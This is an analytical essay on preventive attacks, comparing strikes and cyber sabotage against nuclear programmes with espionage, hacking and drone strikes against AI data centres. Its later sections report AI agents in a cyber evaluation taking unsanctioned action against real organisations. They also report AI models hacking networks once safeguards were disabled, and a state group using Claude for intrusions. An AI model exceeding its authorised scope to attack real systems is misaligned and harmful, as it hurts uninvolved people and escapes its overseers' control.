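Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to show that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite a great deal of waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. Osirak had for years been the standard example of a strike that worked, because Iraq had no bomb when the United States fought it in 1991. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, had already doubted that the strike delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

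Saddam Hussein might have sought a bomb even without the 1981 raid, but the raid still made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to observe. Before it, foreign technicians and inspectors had access to the main site of Iraq's nuclear work. In 1991 American bombers did not attack some of Iraq's nuclear plants because their planners did not know that the plants existed or where they were.

Syria, by contrast, never rebuilt al-Kibar. In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country's response to an attack depends on how far it has mastered the technology, which would explain both cases. A country at an early stage, which depends on foreign suppliers, may find rebuilding too hard. A country partway to mastering the technology may give up or try harder. One that has mastered it can rebuild quickly, and an attack may convince a divided leadership that it needs the bomb. She put Iran in this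 last group in 2011.

Early assessments of the damage from the June 2025 strikes on Iran differed widely. A classified Defense Intelligence Agency report, which the press soon obtained, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. In July the Pentagon publicly said it was closer to two years. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that nobody had established whether the material and equipment had still been at the sites when the bombs fell, or whether Iran could recover them. This uncertainty was itself a drawback, because outsiders now had to guess the location of a stockpile that inspectors had previously weighed.

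On the earlier calculation, a two-year delay prevents only about 10% of the loss the attacker fears. Six months prevents about 2.5%, and the four or five years that Robert Johnson expected in China's case about 20%. Only a government that puts an extreme value on time, or expects to use it for something, would go to war for six months' delay. Israel may be such a government, since in 1981 and 2007 it used delay to wait for its enemies' circumstances to change, as Syria's did.

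Attacks are also hard to time. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that some past attacks did hinder the target's nuclear programme, and that the successful ones came well before the target was close to building a bomb. At that stage the attacker has the least evidence of danger and the weakest case to make to other governments.

### Did openness make sites more vulnerable?

Secrecy clearly helps protect a site, because an attacker has to find it before bombing it. It is less clear that openness itself provokes attacks.

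| Site | What outsiders knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq | Declared and inspected | Iran damaged it in 1980; Israel destroyed it in 1981 |
| Bushehr, Iran | Declared power plant under construction | Iraq bombed it repeatedly in the 1980s |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | Secret until Israel found it | Israel destroyed it in 2007 |
| Fordow, Iran | Secret until 2009, then inspected | The United States bombed it in 2025 |
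| Lanzhou, China | Secret but photographed | No attack |
| Kahuta, Pakistan | Secret but known to India | India planned an attack and held back |
| Some Iraqi plants, 1991 | Unknown to the attackers | Escaped the bombing |

States have bombed both inspected and secret nuclear sites, and the secret ones do not seem to have been safer once an enemy had found them. The table leaves out the largest group, the declared nuclear plants that Japan, Germany, Brazil and many other countries have run for decades without anyone bombing them. Visibility and nuclear technology are therefore not enough to provoke an attack. Unlike these plants, the bombed sites had owners whom an enemy feared.

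Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor even though inspectors had reported no diversion of material, because it distrusted what Iraq would do later. Openness failed to reassure Israel because of the commitment problem. Inspectors can confirm how a government is using a reactor this year, but they can't guarantee that it will let them back in next year.

A state that hides a nuclear programme is also in a weaker position if the programme is discovered. Syria had hidden its reactor at al-Kibar, which made it hard to argue that the reactor was for peaceful purposes, and foreign governments criticised the attack on it much less than they had criticised the attack on Osirak. This is a reason for builders of compute clusters to think twice before hiding one, especially as a gigawatt site is unlikely to stay hidden.

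### How far the comparison with compute clusters holds

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to uranium, the scarce input that states once tried to control. The comparison is useful for thinking about supply chains, but a cluster is a rather different target from a nuclear plant.

Civilian use does not reliably protect a facility. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor and Bushehr was going to produce electricity, yet both were attacked. But inspectors can measure some of what a nuclear plant does, such as how far it has enriched its uranium. Vaynman and Volpe point out, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear technology also has observable infrastructure in a narrow niche, which AI lacks. The owner of a commercial cluster could therefore find it harder than Iraq did to prove that its work was harmless, even if it was. Its best evidence would be its customers, who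 might include companies in the country considering an attack, whereas Osirak had no comparable evidence.

The number of sites matters for AI compute in almost the same way as it did for nuclear programmes. Israel could set back Iraq or Syria by destroying one building, but China in 1964 and Iran in 2025 had several sites, some of which their adversaries misunderstood or could not reach. American AI companies already have a number of very large sites, so losing one would hurt its owner much more than the country. A national project that moved most of the best chips into one desert compound would give up that advantage and recreate, on a larger scale, Iraq's dependence on a single reactor at Osirak.

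How quickly an owner could replace a cluster depends on the supply of chips as well as on construction. During the Second World War the Allies attacked the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway because it supplied Germany's nuclear programme with heavy water, the programme's main bottleneck. They bombed the plant and later sank a ferry carrying its remaining output. The closest equivalent in AI is probably a chip factory in Taiwan rather than a data centre in Tennessee. An American company that lost a cluster could order new chips as long as that factory was working. A Chinese company would have to compete for the smaller number that Huawei makes, so a strike on a Chinese cluster might do more lasting harm.

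The clearest difference between AI and nuclear programmes is that a model can be copied and uranium cannot. A bomb's worth of uranium takes years to produce. Even so, Iran may have moved its stockpile before it was bombed. An AI company that lost its cluster would still have any model it had copied elsewhere, but it would need chips to run it, and losing a large cluster could limit how many copies it ran. That limit might matter a great deal if the attacker feared millions of AI systems working at once, but it would matter less if the attacker feared a single discovery the model had already made.

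No agreed quantity of computing power corresponds to a bomb, either. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a rough measure of what a first weapon needs. Begin had an even clearer marker, the date Iraq would start its reactor. A leader watching a cluster has no such date, which makes it easier to put off an attack and harder to justify one to allies. Since the useful time to strike would be before or during training, the attacker would have to act when the site's purpose was most in doubt, as Israel did at Osirak.

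Private ownership changes who bears the losses from an attack, but it did not protect Norsk Hydro's plant in wartime. An attack can also scare off outsiders on whom a project depends. France, which had been a critical supplier, refused to help Iraq's programme after the raid. A strike on a commercial cluster might likewise scare off insurers, lenders and foreign customers, and so slow down sites that were not hit. But American technology companies depend far less on outsiders than Iraq did, and their government would have strong reason to step in. If it took over the work and classified it, the attacker would have helped to create a secret military project, much as Braut-Hegghammer found had happened in Iraq.

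Fuhrmann and Kreps's predictors give an uncertain answer for China and the United States. Their interests diverge sharply, but their last large-scale fight was in Korea, more than seventy years ago. America's democracy ought to lower the risk, since every country that Fuhrmann lists as having been struck while it had no nuclear weapons was undemocratic. It would be unwise to rely on that, because many of the attackers were democracies themselves, and an American president's election may not reassure officials in Beijing. *Unfair fights* implies that preventive war should be less likely between China and the United States than it was between Israel and Syria, because the gap in power is narrower.

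The largest difference is whether the builder has nuclear weapons, which favour restraint. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not destroy the countries that bombed them. In 1969 China had a small and vulnerable arsenal that could still have done terrible damage, and the Soviet Union did not attack, although its own arsenal was far stronger. China and the United States today each have a much more secure ability to retaliate than China had then. Nuclear weapons have not always prevented attack, though. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, and missed. Israel had nuclear weapons, but Iraq was already at war with the United States, Israel's main ally, and had little left to lose. Israel did not retaliate.

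## Espionage and cyber sabotage

Governments have spied on almost every foreign nuclear programme that worried them and bombed only a few. Spying is also the most likely response to a large compute cluster, and covert sabotage is probably the next most likely. The two are hard to separate because a hacker with enough access to a network to copy its files can often damage it too.

### Spies at Los Alamos

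The United States tried hard to hide its atomic bomb project. The only public address for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, was a post office box in Santa Fe. At least two physicists there still spied for the Soviet Union, and neither knew about the other's spying.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee working in Britain, offered to help Soviet intelligence in 1941, before Los Alamos existed. He came to the laboratory with the British team in 1944, and in June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall joined the laboratory at eighteen and looked for a Soviet contact in New York while on leave in October 1944. The Soviet bomb of August 1949 was nearly a copy of the American design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway thought espionage had saved the Soviet Union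 one or two years.

In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed that the scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing research might similarly hint that it was working on something secret.

Both spies worked on the project, so neither had to find Los Alamos. Hall's motive is more relevant here. He explained decades later that he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons after the war. Strategists now expect a lasting AI lead to cause much the same fear in Beijing. AI laboratories employ many people with strong opinions about who should control the technology. If a government announced a project to win permanent dominance, some of them might pass secrets to a rival, as Hall did, however well the building was guarded.

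### What a spy would want

The obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief with that file could run the model and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. But weights lose value as better models appear, and they don't show how to build the next one.

Research methods stay useful for longer, and a researcher can memorise some of the most important ones. If Kaplan is right that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, a few pages of notes on how Anthropic trains its models could help a Chinese laboratory more than photographs of every data centre in Tennessee.

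A government that feared a bid for dominance would also want to know the builder's plans, the results of unpublished tests, who was allowed to use the strongest models and what officials had told the president. That information would best show whether the government's fear was justified.

None of this is visible from outside, and a thief does not have to break into the largest site to get it. A company that sells access to a model often runs copies in several data centres, and its researchers may work in offices far from the chips. A secret national project would probably keep fewer copies, so its compound would matter more to thieves but also be easier to guard.

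### Recent thefts

In the best-documented recent case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former Google software engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

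Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying the files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese company was trying to recruit him. He then founded his own company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure.

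In August, a judge threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding, a former Google engineer, but upheld his convictions for stealing AI secrets (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors had said Ding intended to benefit two entities that the Chinese government controlled, but the judge found too little evidence that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit that government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

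The American government still treated the case as a matter between states. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The entities belonged to his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction.

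The documents were valuable because Ding planned to build clusters like Google's. But his access came from working at Google, and his motive was a business opportunity he saw in China. He would have had both even if Google had hidden its data centres underground.

Other complaints have concerned models that anyone can use. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic made a similar accusation in February 2026 against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Companies that do this are attracted by a good product they can reach through the internet, regardless of the size of the building where it runs.

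State hackers have also used AI models for espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, so the campaign was not aimed at AI clusters in particular.

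Public cases probably give a distorted picture, because the most successful thefts may remain undiscovered. Ding copied files to an account in his own name on his employer's cloud service, and a professional intelligence service would presumably be harder to detect. But in the known cases, thieves targeted people, documents and products, and there is no sign that a satellite picture of a large building prompted any of these thefts.

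### Theft as a substitute for attack

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns American planners against assuming that China wants to stop American progress. Its leaders might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive early work, learning from it, and counting on China to use the technology more effectively. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Under this strategy, espionage would be a priority, but attacking a cluster in Memphis would destroy a source of useful research.

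The idea fits China's published "AI Plus" plan, which is mostly about adoption. In the race game described earlier, theft would raise the payoff of the country that finishes second, so the more that country expects to steal, the less it has to gain from a war.

Theft can only partly reassure a government, however. China has far fewer advanced chips, so it could not run as many copies of a stolen model as the United States. A thief also remains some months behind and has to keep stealing. Leaders may accept this in a race that lasts for decades, but not if they expect the first country past some threshold to gain a permanent lead.

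A rival could also lose access it already had. Suppose Chinese intelligence had followed an American project from inside for two years, and then new security measures shut it out just as the project approached superintelligence. China would lose both its way of keeping up and its best source of reassurance, and would have to decide what to do from satellite photographs. Katzke and Futerman warn that tight security leaves force as the remaining option, and their warning would apply most strongly then. Strong security from the start might be less alarming, because the rival would have no access to lose.

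Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a related difficulty for a world in which countries hold back for fear of sabotage. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch progress and interfere with it. It is hard to see how a company would aim for that level of security or know it had reached it.

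Successful theft may also shift the risk of attack to the thief's cluster. If China stole an American model that had given the United States a monopoly on AGI, Chinese leaders would have less reason to attack American data centres. But if Burdette and Demelash are right about how far states will go to preserve such a monopoly, American leaders would have more reason to attack the Chinese data centres running the copy.

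### Whether spying calms a rival

Spying can make a government less afraid. Fuchs told Moscow roughly how much uranium and plutonium the Americans were producing, so Soviet officials could estimate how few bombs the Americans had. An agent inside an AI project might similarly report that a celebrated training run had produced disappointing results, or that most of the chips were being used to answer customers' questions.

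But spies can also frighten the people they work for. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began ordering its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said later that his colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow expected them. Gordievsky's own reports to Britain had a calming effect by helping to convince Western leaders that the Soviet fear was genuine and that they should be more careful. If a government has decided that a cluster threatens its survival, its intelligence officers could easily start sending the alarming reports it expects, whether or not they believe them.

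Accurate intelligence can lead to an attack too, as the photographs from inside al-Kibar did. A well-placed agent in China in 1964 could have corrected the American analysts' mistake about Baotou, but would also have told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Lanzhou was the plant to hit.

Anyone who wants to aim a missile at a large AI cluster can already get its coordinates from satellite images. A spy mainly adds knowledge of the inside: which systems the work depends on, who runs them and what the chips are doing. Some of that could reassure a worried government. The rest is very useful for sabotaging the site, though of little use for bombing it.

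### Stuxnet

The most famous act of cyber sabotage was the attack on Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, with a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Stuxnet. The journalist David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in June 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it together, in an operation that began under President Bush and that President Obama expanded. Neither government has officially admitted this.

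Enrichment plants use centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin extremely fast to separate the lighter uranium that a bomb needs from the rest. The attackers wanted to break Iran's centrifuges slowly and make the failures look like accidents. An early version of the worm interfered with the flow of gas through the machines, and a later one changed their speed. Operators in the plant's control room saw normal readings. Sanger's sources said they had hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own engineers.

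Natanz's control systems had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the code inside. The Americans first sent in a program to map the plant's computers and send back the information needed to build the worm. They then tested the worm on centrifuges of the type used at Natanz.

In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, or about 11%. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear programmes, concluded from inspectors' reports that Stuxnet had probably destroyed them. Iran's centrifuges were already unreliable, and Kim Zetter writes in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) that Iran normally replaced up to 10% of them a year. Stuxnet may therefore have destroyed about as many in a few months as Iran normally replaced in a year.

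The worm then spread beyond Natanz, infecting around 100,000 computers in many countries. A security company in Belarus identified it in June 2010, and within months specialists had worked out what it was for.

Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at eighteen months to two years, but that other experts were sceptical because enrichment had recovered. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of damage circumstantial and pointed out that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period when the worm was supposed to be reducing it. She also thought the attack had made Iran more careful about protecting its plants and might in the end have helped the country.

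In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that only rich and experienced governments could have gathered the intelligence and done the rehearsals behind the Stuxnet worm, and that they achieved only modest results. Many people had seen the worm as proof that hacking now let weak countries hurt strong ones, but Lindsay thought it showed nearly the opposite. He thought such attacks were most attractive when fear of retaliation ruled out open force, because the attacker could do a little damage without starting a war.

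Barzashka's doubts about the damage seem well founded, but Sanger reported that Washington also wanted the operation to persuade Israel that it need not bomb Iran. The operation did better on that measure. Israel did not bomb Natanz until June 2025, fifteen years after the worm came to light, although many other things also held Israel back. Iran did not respond with missiles, but American officials blamed Iranian hackers for wiping about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, in 2012 and for disrupting American banks' websites. Some of these attacks may have been revenge.

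### Sabotaging an AI project

Covert sabotage suits a state that fears a rival's AI project but fears war more. It costs far less than a military strike, it need not kill anyone, and the saboteur can deny it. Large computer systems also fail often on their own, so a victim might take a long time to suspect that a failure was deliberate. When Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours.

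Sabotage may achieve little, judging by the same figures. Meta's chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful work, because engineers save a model's progress regularly and can restart from the last copy. A saboteur who merely stops a training run may delay it by a few hours. To cause a delay of months, the saboteur would have to damage something slow to replace, or spoil the work without being noticed. Either takes detailed knowledge of the project and carries more risk of discovery. The owner will also probably fix whatever weakness the saboteur used, which makes the next attempt harder.

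Even a short delay can be worth having if the expected losses from causing it are small enough. In the earlier model, the shift in power would take 0.4 of the stake a year from the weaker state, and a six-month delay is worth about 0.01 a year to that state. If the only danger was that discovery might lead to a conventional war with a loss of 0.1, sabotage would be worthwhile if the chance of that war was below about one in ten. If the loss would be 0.6 because the other side might use nuclear weapons, the chance would have to be below about one in sixty, or about one in 370 for a one-month delay.

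Those limits are loose enough that a frightened government might well accept them, particularly since cyberattacks have rarely led to war so far. But they also make it unwise to repeat the attack too often. If each act of sabotage had a 1% chance of starting a war, twenty of them together would have about an 18% chance.

Sabotage can escalate in several ways. The owner might retaliate against the saboteur's clusters, and each side might then try to do more damage than it had suffered. A commercial site could have customers from several countries, so one attack might draw in governments that had no part in the dispute. Malware might also spread beyond its target by accident, as Stuxnet did. If sabotage works only briefly, the leaders who ordered it may conclude that they must either give up or use force.

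Suspicion can do harm even after an attack is over. According to Sanger, the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to watch the machines and report by radio. An AI company that had suffered one proven attack might start to suspect foreign sabotage whenever an experiment failed. If its government shared that suspicion, it could retaliate over an ordinary hardware fault.

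### When the victim finds an intruder

Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that network intrusions create a particularly bad form of the security dilemma. A state may break into a rival's systems only to learn its plans, but the same access would help it attack later. A rival that discovers the intrusion cannot tell its purpose, so it has good reason to prepare for the worst. Before the Stuxnet worm reached Natanz, for example, another program mapped the plant. An Iranian engineer who found that program at the time would have seen only espionage.

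A victim can sometimes work out an intruder's purpose from the intruder's choice of targets. In February 2024 American agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they said worked for the Chinese state, had been inside the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis, partly because a spy would have little reason to target them. China denied any involvement.

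An AI cluster contains both secrets worth stealing and machinery worth breaking, so an intruder could plausibly be after either. The owner might mistake a thief for a saboteur and retaliate for an attack that nobody intended. It could also misread preparations for sabotage as another attempt to steal the weights.

The owner may not know that a foreign state is responsible for a breach. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that the company's executives believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI. They may have been right, but during a tense race towards superintelligence a government might be less willing to assume that a hacker had no such link.

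Intrusions can now also come from AI systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, writes that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. If such an agent broke into a Chinese laboratory, the traces would lead back to an American company or a British government institute, and officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the break-in.

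Mueller treats attribution as one of the main differences between possible attacks. Everybody would know about a large missile strike and soon learn who was behind it, whereas hacking, sabotage or even assassination might stay hidden. A state cannot easily deter attacks by threatening punishment if it does not expect to find the culprit. Uncertainty could also help keep the peace, since a government unsure who attacked it has an excuse to do nothing.

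### The price of a break-in

Stuxnet took two governments years of work. In December 2026 AISI published evidence that one part of such an operation, getting through a company's network, now takes much less work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of an imaginary company doing sensitive commercial research.

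Earlier tests of this kind contained a weakness planted for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, and security experts reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in and completed the task in all twelve of its attempts, without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

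Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. AISI reported that in April the best model available, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed an easier test on a small, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts.

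The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and that the network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI still regards the result as a minimum, because solving this one network does not show the limit of what the models could do.

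The test therefore does not show that anybody could break into Colossus 2 for $168, or that a model could stay hidden in a live network or do lasting damage there, which were the hard parts of Stuxnet. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate evaluation on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

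Even so, an attacker can afford many attempts when each one is cheap. Suppose each independent attempt on a well-defended network had a 1% chance of success. A hundred attempts would cost about $17,000 and have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, because defenders would notice some of the failures and respond. But a cluster like Colossus 2 costs tens of billions of dollars, so a state could spend thousands of times as much on attacks and still spend little compared with the cluster's cost. Mueller makes the general point that a small chance of success normally deters an attacker only if trying is expensive, and some ways of attacking AI projects cost very little.

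A foreign intelligence service could not simply buy this ability at the December price, because OpenAI's public version has safeguards and the company restricts access to the more permissive one. The service might steal the weights of such a model and use it to hack, which would make espionage a new route to sabotage. It could also wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to catch up. In the summer of 2026 AISI found that the best of these matched the cyber skills that leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would be free to download by about the middle of 2027. AISI warned that open models might not match the most recent jumps so quickly.

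Defenders can use the same models. A company can run one against its own network, fix what it finds and try again, which is good value at a few hundred dollars. Fearon suggests, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that a leap in offensive hacking should bring a similar one in defence, so the net effect between equally advanced countries is unclear. The rate of repairs provides some support for this. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

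Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is less optimistic. Dave Chismon, a senior official there, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At that time, nobody had seen attacks increase as quickly as repairs. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks by late November, though the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses that their victims had failed to fix.

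The owner of a frontier cluster is better prepared than most of those victims because it has money, skilled staff and often the strongest models months before anyone else. But it depends on suppliers, contractors and electricity companies that have none of these advantages, and it can't repair their networks.

The United States, whose companies have the best models and the largest clusters, probably has the advantage in both attack and defence at present. It could delay a Chinese project more easily than China could delay an American one. Chinese leaders would know this, and might reasonably worry more about protecting their cluster in Horinger from hackers than about hacking the one in Memphis.

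## Physical attacks on data centres

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres from the air. Each was already at war, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worried that a country at peace would bomb a rival's cluster to stop it from pulling ahead. The strikes are still the best evidence of what makes a government bomb a data centre. They also help to show whether a site's visibility gives an attacker a reason to strike or only makes the site easier to target.

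### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

After war began between Iran and the United States and Israel in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. AWS told customers that the attacks had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that water from the fire suppression systems had caused further damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

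Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline six months later. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with their own power supply, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reported that AWS said on 15 September it had permanently lost the data in one UAE zone and in every zone in Bahrain, and was still trying to recover data in two other UAE zones. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

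Little about these sites suggests that Iran was trying to stop an AI project. The companies that train the strongest models do most of that work in the United States, and Iran is not competing to build such models. In March its Revolutionary Guards also declared that organisations in the Middle East with ties to 18 American technology and AI companies were legitimate targets, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). Tehran apparently saw AI companies as part of American power, much as Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind. But the list included Cisco, which makes network equipment, and HP, best known for computers and printers, so it does not suggest that Iran feared superintelligence.

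Wartime pressure better explains the attacks. Iran could not easily strike Tennessee, but it could strike American property across the Gulf, and damage there also hurt the governments that hosted American troops. Iran needed to know where Amazon's data centres were to attack them, but it would have had the same reasons to do so if Amazon had kept their addresses secret.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

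Stargate UAE comes closest to the large, well-advertised cluster that the theory describes. During a visit by President Trump in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus that would cover ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026.

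The campus is named after Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds AI infrastructure. The UAE got access to Nvidia chips and other American technology, and in return agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. A government hostile to Washington would have seen the campus as an American project in an Arab country.

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the site's location was not public at the time, and that two people familiar with the matter confirmed it. The cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and had already been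 attacked by Iran. Reuters reported damage to Amazon's sites, but no strike on Stargate UAE.

The builders had advertised the project but kept its address quiet, and Iran found the address anyway. The publicity seems to have made the site more useful to threaten, because a threat to a project that two presidents had celebrated could alarm investors across the Gulf in a way that a threat to an unknown warehouse would not. Iran's quarrel was still with the United States and its hosts.

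Stargate UAE's fame and size did not make it Iran's first target, but it is harder to say why Iran struck three ordinary cloud sites and left it alone. The cluster was unfinished and had few customers, so an attack would have caused less immediate disruption. Iran may have thought the threat would lose value once carried out. The air base may also have been well defended.

The threat and the attacks on Amazon affected the plan. By September, four people familiar with the project expected the campus to become a network of data centres spread across the country, with stronger protection against air attack. The first phase was going ahead with some changes. G42 said work was progressing as planned, though it kept the details under review. OpenAI said it was still working with the UAE and making "good progress". Neither company announced a change in OpenAI's role. Reuters could not establish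 how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan.

In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if the fighting resumed. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Amazon and the other American companies with data centres in the region cannot promise customers that such disruption will not happen again, and that the cost of insuring these sites has risen.

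### Russia and Ukraine

Russia started the exchange of attacks on data centres in the war in Ukraine. According to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026), from 23 September 2026 Russia damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies and attacked some of them more than once. The Russian Defence Ministry said the data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. But Meduza also reports that Russia called the campaign a "mandatory digital detox", which sounds more like an attempt to make civilians miserable. The strikes disrupted internet access and television broadcasts. Ukraine limited the damage by keeping critical data on servers in allied countries.

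Ukraine began hitting Russian data centres about two weeks later.

| Date in October | Site | Owner or main user | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire; all operations stopped |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules disabled |
| 11 | Vladimir region | Yandex | Whole site offline |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Damage to buildings under construction |
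| 18 | St Petersburg | VKontakte | Services interrupted |

Yandex is often called Russia's Google. Sberbank is the country's biggest bank and also develops AI, and VKontakte is its equivalent of Facebook.

Kaluga was the largest of the Yandex sites. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the campus at 1.4 million square feet (about 130,000 square metres). Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, gave the site's design capacity as 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Colossus 2 in Memphis has about twenty times as much power for its computing hardware alone.

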